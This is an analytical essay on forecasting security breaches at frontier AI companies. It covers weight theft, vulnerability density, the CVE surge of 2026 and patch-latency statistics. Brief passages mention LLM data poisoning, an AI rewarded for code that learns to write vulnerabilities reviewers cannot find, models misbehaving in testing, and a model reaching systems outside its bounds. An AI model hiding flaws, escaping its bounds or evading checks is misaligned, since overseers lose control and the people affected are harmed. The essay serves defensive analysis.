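A frontier AI company would lose money if its weights were stolen, but its incentive to prevent the theft could still be much too weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and that spending an extra $500 million a year on security would cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 2%. The company would save an expected $300 million a year, less than the security would cost. The expected saving for everyone, including the company, would be $3 billion a year.

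Courts could close some of the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei supports that but also wants regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough, because the incentives would still be misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the worst outcomes would cost it no more than moderately bad ones.

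Competition weakens the incentive further, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. In the second essay, Amodei describes an opposing force. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take much more interest in it. This may work for practices that outsiders can see, but a job candidate can't easily tell how well a company guards its weights, so Anderson's problem of hidden quality remains.

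### Six weeks in a race

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around Anthropic's model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing its models' capabilities.

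Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence that AI developers will give up time for security than the pauses of the previous summer. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some training for weeks that summer after their models had misbehaved.

It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause,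 so a six-week gap in pretraining delays progress by much less than six weeks.

This estimate covers only speed, not how much safer the weights will be in January. But if it is roughly right, a company can give its security team six more weeks without falling far behind. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although one morning's trading proves little and the essay contained other news.

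Outsiders can't yet check what Anthropic bought. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a training run and would have paused anyway. To answer, outsiders would need a record of how the company used its computers before and during the delay. To judge the security work, an auditor would need to know what share of its research budget each company spends on protecting its weights, how many people and machines can read those weights, and how these numbers change from year to year. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Lifland supports the idea. Evaluators with that access could collect these figures.

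Staged attacks would test whether security spending protects model weights better than a comparison of companies' spending and breaches would. The companies that attract the most attacks probably spend the most, so a simple comparison might suggest that spending causes breaches. Thefts of weights are also too rare, and too easy to miss, to measure success by. An auditor could hire independent teams, give each the same budget and time, and record how many reached the weights and how many the company caught. If ten teams all failed, the auditor could rule out a success rate above about 26% with 95% confidence, since at that rate ten straight failures would happen only about one time in twenty. Repeating the test after a large rise in spending would show whether the money had made the weights harder to reach, at least for attackers with the hired teams' resources.

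## The case that ordinary software is the wrong comparison

Until someone runs enough staged attacks to measure an AI company's security directly, forecasters depend on the record of other organisations. Some critics think that record is a poor guide to AI security, and they make two arguments that people often conflate. The conceptual argument is that nobody is trying to defeat a developer who trains a model, so lessons from computer security don't apply. The statistical argument is that a frontier AI company resembles several kinds of organisation with different breach rates, and there isn't enough data to determine which rate to use.

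### Training without an enemy

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) makes the conceptual argument against Yudkowsky's advice that alignment researchers adopt the security mindset. Pope takes that advice to assume that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment problems will be hard, and he sees no reason why they should. Neural networks tolerate changes of a kind that would ruin a security system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, or join parts of two models without retraining them. In password storage, by contrast, programmers normally add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and adding it after the hash makes the salt nearly useless.

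These examples show that networks withstand careless changes, which is only weak evidence that they would withstand deliberate attacks.

Pope's main argument is that attackers adapt to defences, while in training "there's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise." If a company's defence blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers switch to the ones that work, and soon the defence blocks almost none. But if a training method gives a model good values 99% of the time, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training, won't change to make the method fail more often.

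An attacker can keep trying until something works, whereas a developer who trains one model takes a 1% risk of failure only once. Over fifty models, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 40%. Pope expects developers to get close to 100% reliability by, for example, training several models and having them check each other. If failures were independent, two models would both fail only once in 10,000 times. But models trained in the same way could fail in the same way, just as a thief who can read a disk gets all seven keys hidden on it.

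Pope also points out that security experts can usually agree on whether someone has broken a system, while alignment researchers often can't. One forum user built an example in which training produced a self-reinforcing pattern that took over the training process. About two and a half years later, someone else raised the number of adjustable values in the example from 16 to 1,000 and got very different results. Readers still disagreed about what this implied for real models. Such disagreement also makes forecasting difficult, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without agreeing on what counts as a failure.

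### Where an adversary appears

Pope accepts that adversaries appear once a model is in use, because some users search for inputs that make it misbehave. But a vulnerable model isn't necessarily misaligned. Pope argues that any human would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and that what matters is whether a person or an AI avoids such situations. That is a reasonable standard for judging a model's values, but it doesn't help a company whose model has just followed an attacker's instructions.

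Pope also accepts that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. One commenter thought Pope had thereby conceded the argument, since AI development aims to create intelligence and the opponent could come from inside the system. Pope replied that an AI becomes an adversary only after training has gone wrong, and that the laws governing training are not adversarial. The commenter agreed about the laws, but argued that developers need a security mindset earlier, when they choose the training data and the rule for scoring answers, because most choices would produce an AI with the wrong aims. Pope thinks developers have already made enormous progress on that problem.

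Yudkowsky's own position doesn't require an enemy. In MIRI's dialogue, the security expert says the trouble comes from optimisation, meaning any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes. A later forum post, *training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, describes an experiment in which Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations that had few adults. Some populations became less fertile, but in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Similarly, an AI rewarded for code in which reviewers find no vulnerabilities may learn to write vulnerabilities that reviewers can't find. A commenter objected that false assumptions also cause disasters in reactors and aircraft, which don't understand what they are doing. That is true, but training can make an AI better at exploiting its designers' mistakes, which doesn't happen with a reactor.

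Outsiders can also interfere with training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Nearly the same number of malicious examples corrupted each model, even though the largest trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat.

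Pope's argument therefore bears on only one security threat, a model that breaks out by itself, because only that threat depends mainly on alignment. Human adversaries steal weights, take over accounts and break into business systems no matter how well training goes, and Pope concedes that they also jailbreak models. If Pope is right, few models will try to break out, and a forecast of breakouts that treats every model as a hacker will be too high. The rate isn't zero, though, since a model under test reached systems outside its bounds in July 2026.

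### Which organisations count as similar

Estimating the chance of any kind of break-in raises what statisticians call the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a plane will crash, an analyst could count crashes among all planes, planes of the same make, or planes the same airline flew in the past ten years, and would probably get a different answer from each group. Similarly, a frontier AI company could be compared with technology firms, cloud providers, defence contractors or weapons laboratories.

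The choice of reference class can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Dean put the staff of the leading US AI company at about 1,000 in 2024. At the Manhattan Project's spy rate of 0.5%, the expected number of spies in that company would be five, and the chance of at least one would be 99%. With a reference class that had a hundredth of that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 5%. Freitas Groff (2023) compared reference classes for a more extreme event, human extinction caused by AI by 2070, and got estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

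Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that past cases support a forecast only to the extent that their causes resemble those of the new case. Car insurers forecast well because using a different set of past accidents might change their estimates by only about 20%. Geopolitical forecasts are less reliable, and human extinction has no useful precedent. A break-in at an AI company is probably harder to predict than car accidents but easier than geopolitical events, since spies and criminals have stolen from companies many times, though seldom anything like model weights. Past breaches could therefore still support useful forecasts even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction.

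*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) says that a reference class must be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable. For AI security, the past victims in the class should have faced the same attackers, held the same kind of asset and used the same defences. The class should also include enough cases to measure a rate, and conditions should have stayed stable.

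None of the four classes meets all these criteria. Technology firms provide the most cases, but few of them face the most capable attackers. On the RAND scale that Dean uses, a major criminal operation has about ten people and up to $1 million, while a top-priority operation by a leading state has about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes AI labs as facing state threats that no single company can handle alone. Defence contractors and weapons laboratories face such attackers, and their secrets resemble model weights more closely than customer records do. But there are fewer of them, governments may keep their breaches secret, and a wartime laboratory could control its staff in ways that an AI company can't. Cloud providers run similar servers, but only a few are large enough to compare.

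*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a single developer may protect its products well and its trade secrets poorly. A cloud provider's breach rate might therefore suit the servers that run the model, while a startup's might suit the research office. The same paper counts at least two frontier AI companies that have had research stolen, and considers further unknown cases likely. Two cases are too few to estimate a separate rate for frontier AI companies with any precision. Even if there were no unknown cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about an eighth of the measured rate to 3.6 times that rate.

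Insurers face the same trade-off. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) sorts cyber losses by type of incident and by group of policyholders. If an insurer sorted 1,000 breaches into five types and twenty groups, each of the 100 combinations would hold ten breaches on average. With ten breaches, the 95% confidence interval would run from about half the measured rate to 1.8 times it. Adding older data would help only if conditions had stayed the same, and the paper calls the cyber environment "highly non-stationary".

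Throwing out the record altogether would still be a mistake. Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team expected to finish a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's expert about similar projects, the expert recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on anyway and took eight years. An AI company risks the same error if it dismisses other companies' breach rates because it considers its own situation special. Flyvbjerg accepts that good classes of comparable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that outcomes can be more extreme than any past case.

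### Adjusting the record for AI

A forecaster can start from an imperfect rate and adjust it for the ways in which AI development differs from ordinary software.

| Feature of AI development | Software pattern | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared open-source components | Repeats | One flaw can expose many companies at once |
| Contractors | Repeats | Outside staff hold logins that attackers can steal |
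| Central hosting | Breaks for the better | The developer can fix its own servers without waiting for customers |
| Behaviour learned rather than written | Breaks for the worse | A jailbreak may leave no faulty line of code to correct |
| One small file holding most of the value | Breaks for the worse | A single theft can take most of the value, permanently |
| AI attackers | Breaks for the worse | Attacks need less skilled labour |
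| AI defenders | Breaks for the better | Owners can find flaws in their own code first |

These features affect different kinds of compromise. An intruder who wants payroll records faces ordinary software and staff, so the ordinary breach rate is a fair starting estimate. That rate needs much more adjustment to predict jailbreaks or theft of model weights.

AI development can repeat software's supply-chain problems and extend them beyond code. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that developers often build on other people's datasets and pretrained models, with little or no knowledge of how those were made. A poisoned dataset could then spread from one supplier to many products, as flawed code does.

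RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because they result from its investments in data, algorithms and computing. Because so much value is in one file, a company can keep it on a few well-guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that research insights are much harder to contain, since they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper lists 44 ways for an attacker to get them. The experts consulted for it rated routes through people, such as an employee's careless conversation, as highly feasible even for amateurs. A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of the research insight that made them valuable.

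AI tools help both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US firms, including Anthropic, that used a frontier AI model to search their own and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Their disclosures more than doubled relative to those of firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using the model, which were mainly Chinese, and the 13 firms took no longer to fix vulnerabilities. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points,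 from 1.4%.

That fall overstates the improvement, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. If attackers exploit 14 flaws either way, a firm that discloses 2,500 flaws instead of 1,000 cuts the exploited share from 1.4% to below 0.6%. Mosk's results suggest that publishing many more flaws didn't help attackers, but they don't show whether customers installed the fixes. Anthropic also chose which firms took part, and less capable firms might gain less.

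Defenders may also lose access to their AI tools. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the UK National Cyber Security Centre's view that defenders need to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. But it also describes the tools as unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems, and warns that access to them can be revoked. A frontier AI company is less likely to lose access because it makes its own models, and it can search its own systems for vulnerabilities before outsiders have an equally good tool. It keeps that advantage only until a competitor catches up or someone steals the model.

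## Whether past rates of finding flaws can be projected forward

A head start in finding vulnerabilities helps much more if there are few to find. Suppose a company finds and fixes 90 flaws in its systems, and an attacker then comes across three of the original flaws at random. If the systems had 100 flaws to begin with, there is about a 73% chance that the company has already fixed all three. If they had 10,000, at least one of the attacker's three will almost certainly still work.

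Security researchers call flaws sparse when each fix leaves attackers with noticeably less to find, and dense when fixes hardly reduce the supply. Bug-hunting makes a system safer when its flaws are sparse. When they are dense, announcing a flaw may even help attackers, because many users are slow to install the fix. The density of flaws also affects forecasts. People who keep searching equally hard should keep finding flaws at about the same rate if flaws are dense, but if they are sparse, that rate has to fall, and a forecast based on past discoveries will be too high.

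Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they have mostly estimated how many remain by checking whether discoveries slow down as software gets older.

### Do discoveries slow down?

The best-known case for dense flaws is Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Any one version of a program ships with a fixed set of flaws, so if fixing them noticeably reduces the number left, people should find fewer as the version ages. Rescorla tested this on four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, using ICAT, a public US vulnerability database, as it stood in May 2003. Each system had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws. No trend line for any of the four showed a statistically significant decline. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and of the years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline.

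Rescorla then worked out the most favourable case for bug-hunting. If people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left, the rate falls exponentially, and the chance that someone finds a particular flaw within t months is

P(found within t) = 1 − exp(−t/θ),

where θ is the average time to discovery. Pooling 1,391 flaws from many programs gave a θ of 48.6 months, or a 22% chance of discovery within a year. Even this is probably too high, because the newest programs in the data had existed for too short a time to have any old flaws, which makes the decline look steeper.

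That chance matters because publishing a flaw leads to attacks on people who haven't installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there is no harm unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. The attacker then uses it in secret for a while, at an additional cost of C_priv, before it becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

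p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 22%, the secret attacks would have to do more than 3.5 times as much harm as the public ones. If flaws are so dense that p is close to zero, disclosure does only harm. Rescorla concluded that the industry should put somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into installing fixes faster and recovering from attacks.

When Rescorla (2004) defended the argument on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon disputed that p is small, saying that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla agreed that the question was open. The paper also allows that bug-hunting may be worthwhile if a company can fix a flaw without announcing it, because the fix then gives attackers much less help. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can often fix flaws this way.

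Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test with better data. ICAT often left out older versions of a program that had the same flaw, which made flaws look newer than they were. Ozment and Schechter searched the source code of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for the release that introduced each flaw. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already in the code when that period began.

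Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. This is a decline of about 18% a year, slower than the roughly 26% a year for memory-safety flaws in Android. Half of the older flaws that people found had survived at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end of the study, but only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably.

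Discoveries in OpenBSD slowed only slightly each year, and OpenBSD is a favourable case for finding a decline. Its developers had prioritised security for years, which is partly why Ozment and Schechter chose it. If they had found no decline there, they would hardly have expected one elsewhere. They also could not measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline may have come from people losing interest in old code. *Software Security Economics* looked for diminishing returns in three open-source projects, including the Apache web server, and found no evidence that developers were fixing vulnerabilities at a falling rate.

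Some flaws may be sparse and others dense. Rescorla suggested that a few flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while the number of others is large and hardly falls. In that case, people find the easy flaws first, and the rest take more and more effort to find. Böhme and Falk (2020) called this the "exponential cost of vulnerability discovery". They studied fuzzing, in which a computer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures.

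If the computing needed to find flaws grows exponentially, doubling with each new flaw, the tenth takes 512 times as much as the first. If computing then becomes a thousand times cheaper, the same budget is enough to find only about ten more flaws. Making the same search cheaper therefore produces a burst of discoveries followed by another slowdown. A method that can recognise flaws the old one missed may do much better, because it starts again with flaws that are easy to find.

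### Flaws that their finders kept secret

Public databases leave out flaws that people find and keep for their own use. In 2017 RAND published a study of more than 200 of these flaws from 2002 to 2016. Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* says they came from a company that sells such flaws to governments and other customers. About 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times.

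RAND's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* gives an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw indicated in advance whether it would last.

RAND also measured the collision rate, which is how often outsiders found the same flaws (Ablon 2017, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*). Over a year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. If flaws were lost only in this way, they would last around 17 years on average. The real figure is much lower, partly because developers sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they change the code around it.

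A low collision rate is evidence that flaws are dense, since independent searchers would keep finding the same ones if there were only a few. But RAND's rate probably understates how often searchers find the same flaw. If a second government found a flaw and kept it secret, nobody would count the collision. A company that sells secret flaws also has reason to choose ones that others are unlikely to find. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) warns that the rate can change significantly with the length of time examined.

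Another seller, Exodus Intelligence head Logan Brown, disputed the lifetimes. He told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He also said that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the previous five years. If so, an average that goes back to 2002 would overstate how long a flaw lasted by 2017.

The usual way of reporting flaws depends on different people rarely finding the same one. A researcher who reports a flaw privately commonly gives the developer 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If the chance that someone else discloses the same flaw is 5.7% a year, it is only about 1.4% over those 90 days.

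AI tools may have made that figure obsolete, because people who search the same code with similar models are likely to find the same flaws. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, that three parties reported within six weeks of each other in October 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The developers of the Linux kernel now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. One case and one rule aren't enough to estimate how often separate searchers now find the same flaw, but the Linux developers evidently no longer rely on the old rate.

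Bug-hunting would be more useful if different searchers often found the same flaws. If an AI company searches its own code with the same kind of model its attackers use, the flaws it fixes are more likely to be ones the attackers would have found.

### The forecast for 2026

In February 2026, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, published a median forecast of 59,427 new CVE records for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST's method had missed the 2025 total by only 7.48%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

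In June FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) compares this with the February median, an increase of 11%. jgamblin's update gives a larger increase, of half, only because it starts from a lower baseline of 43,757.

Both forecasts were much too low. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 47,801 records for 2025 and 106,057 for January to November 2026. The 2026 total passed 66,000 in September. If December matches November, the year's total will be about 123,000, twice the February median and above the top of the interval. The monthly figures show how the May update, which jgamblin based on data through April, went wrong.

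| Month of 2026 | jgamblin's May forecast | Records in Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 |

A sound 90% interval should miss one year in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove that FIRST's method was bad. FIRST had also said in February that 70,000 to 100,000 records were entirely possible. The June failure was worse, because by then FIRST had several months of new data and had already noticed the effect of AI. Its earlier median forecasts for 2027 and 2028, 51,018 and 53,289, look even less plausible, since each is lower than the number of records published from August to November 2026 alone.

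Many of the extra records described serious flaws. Flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity, rose from about 41% of the total in October 2025 to 50% in October 2026. Their number rose from 1,718 to 8,492, almost five times as many. A change in who was reporting could have raised the share of severe flaws, but Lbath and colleagues found that severity also rose when they compared the same reporting organisations and the same types of flaw.

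### More flaws, or more people looking?

Software can't have become several times worse in ten months. The number of recorded flaws depends on how many exist, how hard people search for them, and how many of those found are catalogued, and the last two changed a great deal in 2026.

Changes in cataloguing explain most of the early growth. From January to April, the code-hosting company GitHub published 4,313 records, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly by giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. VulnCheck, a company that assigns numbers to flaws nobody else has claimed, published 837, up from 26. A cataloguing change also added records in 2024, when the Linux project gained the right to issue its own and began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes. Flaws can therefore enter the catalogue in large numbers long after people found them.

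In May jgamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1% of the new flaws and wrote, "This is not a vulnerability explosion." jgamblin expected the growth to level off once GitHub finished with its backlog. That was a reasonable reading of the data through April, but the monthly total then tripled.

AI-driven discovery probably explains much of what followed. Epoch AI's data show a large jump in new records around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing. By 22 May, Anthropic said the model had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity bugs, not all of them public. Independent security firms assessed 1,752 of its findings and confirmed 90.6%. OpenAI started a similar programme for trusted partners in May.

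The clearest example is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Two versions later, Mozilla fixed 271 more bugs that AI had found, many of them old. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) says that Mozilla's engineers built the search on top of their existing fuzzing system, so the flaws were in code they had already tested heavily. Mozilla published only 176 CVE records in the first four months of the year, so many of those bugs had no record of their own by then, and a CVE count can miss real discoveries as well as include old ones.

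Nobody knows how much of the total increase is due to AI. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records from 2025 that credit an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 from January to October 2026, which was under 3% of the total. These counts are lower bounds, because most records don't mention a tool. Indirect evidence also suggests that AI had an effect. Records that developers issued for their own software rose to 2.8 times the previous year's number, after never rising to more than 1.3 times in any year since 2019. Records from outside researchers and bounty programmes rose to only 1.6 times the previous year's number. Developers always had access to their own code, so the most likely explanation is that they gained a better way to search it.

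Many more people were also searching for flaws. Among records that credit a finder, the number of different finders rose to 2.6 times the 2025 figure, while the number of records rose to 2.1 times, so each finder had about a fifth fewer records on average. This decline could be an early sign that flaws are getting harder to find, but 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before, and beginners would probably find fewer flaws each even if the supply of flaws were endless.

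The age of the flaws is better evidence that the supply is large. From July to October 2026, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old between 6 and 11 times as often as in 2025. If earlier searches had found nearly all the flaws in old code, a better search should have found few more. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that the supply is running out. However, they could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of flaws in other software, so the ages are weak evidence about most software.

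More known flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks. FIRST's forecasters distinguish between all recorded flaws and those that attackers use or are likely to use soon. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the number of flaws in the second group had stayed largely flat as of the June update. Of 7,773 records that jgamblin expected from GitHub between May and December, only 47 were likely to need urgent action. Doubling the forecast of an AI company's breach rate because the number of CVE records had doubled would therefore be a mistake.

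### When the mathematics is at fault

The surge so far has been in code flaws. Security engineers usually treat the underlying cryptography as sound, because the algorithms are short, public, and have been studied by mathematicians for years. Cryptography therefore seemed a good candidate for a part of computer security with no flaws left to find.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption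 threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. But the announcement weakens the common argument that old systems can be trusted because experts have studied them for years without finding a flaw. That record shows that any remaining flaws are hard for those experts to find, but a new kind of searcher may not have the same difficulty.

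### What can be projected

Past data support some projections better than others. Several kinds of evidence show that flaws often survive for years, including OpenBSD's source code, a seller's secret stockpile and the decade-old flaws reported in 2026. An AI company should assume that its software contains serious unreported flaws, that new code will add more, and that some repairs will fail. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw.

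The number of flaws in a particular system is much harder to project. Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, or about 333 per million. People reported 6.6 per million lines in OpenBSD during Ozment and Schechter's study. At these rates, 100,000 lines of software guarding an AI company's model weights would contain anywhere from less than one flaw to 33. The lower rate counts only reported flaws, and OpenBSD's code is unusually careful. Still, the company could search 100,000 lines many times and avoid changing them, so flaws there could become sparse even if they remain dense in software as a whole.

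The number of records next year is even harder to predict. From July 2025 to September 2026, records that credit an AI system grew 8.8-fold a year. If that continued, they would match the total for October 2026 within about two years, which seems unlikely because people still have to confirm and publish most findings. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched existing code. Others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never get ahead of the supply. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario, based on what happened after earlier advances such as fuzzing, in which the surge peaks and monthly records then halve every 10 to 24 months. The timing of the peak comes from the opinions of three practitioners, so the scenario is closer to an informed guess than a forecast.

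A better test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same AI model and budget, fixing every flaw found before the next search. If three searches found 100, 50 and 25 flaws, the pattern would suggest about 25 left for that model to find. If they found 100, 95 and 90, it would suggest roughly 1,700. The company would then need to repeat the test with a stronger model, because a low yield may only show the limits of the model used. Findings in Firefox rose from 22 to 271 in two versions as the models and search methods improved.

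Researchers could also compare two independent searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two searches found 200 and 150 flaws, with 100 in common, the estimated total would be about 300. With only 10 in common, it would be 3,000. Two similar models would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate too low. A reader of Schneier (2015), *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, raised the further problem that reporting a flaw draws other people's attention to the same part of the code. The searchers would therefore have to keep their results from each other until both had finished.

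If flaws were running out, each confirmed finding should also cost more even as AI gets cheaper, and severe old flaws should become rarer among new reports. A fall in the number of CVE records would be much weaker evidence that flaws are running out. Help Net Security notes that a dip often occurs only because the people who process the reports are ill or on holiday.

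## Whether fixes arrive before attackers do

Whether more known flaws lead to more break-ins depends partly on how quickly developers write fixes, how quickly users install them, and how soon attackers start using the flaws. Some published figures seem to conflict because they measure different parts of this process.

### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve, a tool from medicine, shows patch latency most clearly. Doctors plot the share of patients still alive each week after a diagnosis. Security researchers similarly plot S(t), the share of instances still open t days after the clock starts, where an instance is one flaw on one machine.

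Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives such a curve for critical flaws on CISA's KEV list in 2025, using records from more than 10,000 organisations. The curve starts when CISA adds a flaw to the list, and by then organisations have already patched 15% of the instances.

| Days after KEV listing | Share of instances still open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 21 | 33% |
| 90 | 12% |

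Some instances are still open when a study ends, and an average of the closed ones would leave out the slowest. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, multiplies together the shares that survive each day:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t),

where n_i is the number of instances open and under observation at the start of day i, and d_i is the number that people fix that day. An instance that nobody has fixed still counts for as long as researchers can observe it.

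The median gives only the day on which the curve crosses 50%. Two companies can share a median of nine days even if one has fixed every machine after two weeks and the other still has 9% of its machines open after a year. An attacker who then tries 20 of the second company's machines at random has an 85% chance (1 − 0.91^20) of finding at least one open. The mean equals the area under the curve, so it rises when some machines are fixed late. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular framework for Java programs, Qualys found that the mean time to fix was 5.4 times the median.

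The curve also shows how much protection patching gives. Let a(t) be the share of attacks that arrive on day t. If attackers choose machines without knowing which ones have the patch, then

share of attacks that find the flaw open = sum over all days of a(t) × S(t).

If attacks were spread evenly over the four days in the table, 48% would hit unpatched systems, compared with 74% if they all came on day 0 or day 7. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast organisations patch and when attacks arrive.

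### A slower year for patching

The best-known figures on patching come from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* summarises the 2026 edition, whose patching data cover about 13,000 organisations. These organisations had fully fixed only 26% of their KEV-listed flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Zafran, a security company, adds that the share of flaws they had not fixed at all rose from 12% to 16%. Together, these figures imply that organisations had fixed the other 58% on only some machines.

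Abbasi, in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes the Qualys records behind this part of Verizon's report and gives a median of only 9 days, unchanged from earlier years. The two medians are compatible because Abbasi's is for a single instance, while an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has fixed the last machine. Suppose each machine's delay is independent, with a median of 9 days and a constant chance of a fix each day. The median time until all n machines are patched is the T that solves

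(1 − 2^(−T/9))^n = 1/2.

For 20 machines, T is about 44 days. Real delays are not independent, but the example shows how a company can patch most machines quickly and still take weeks to finish.

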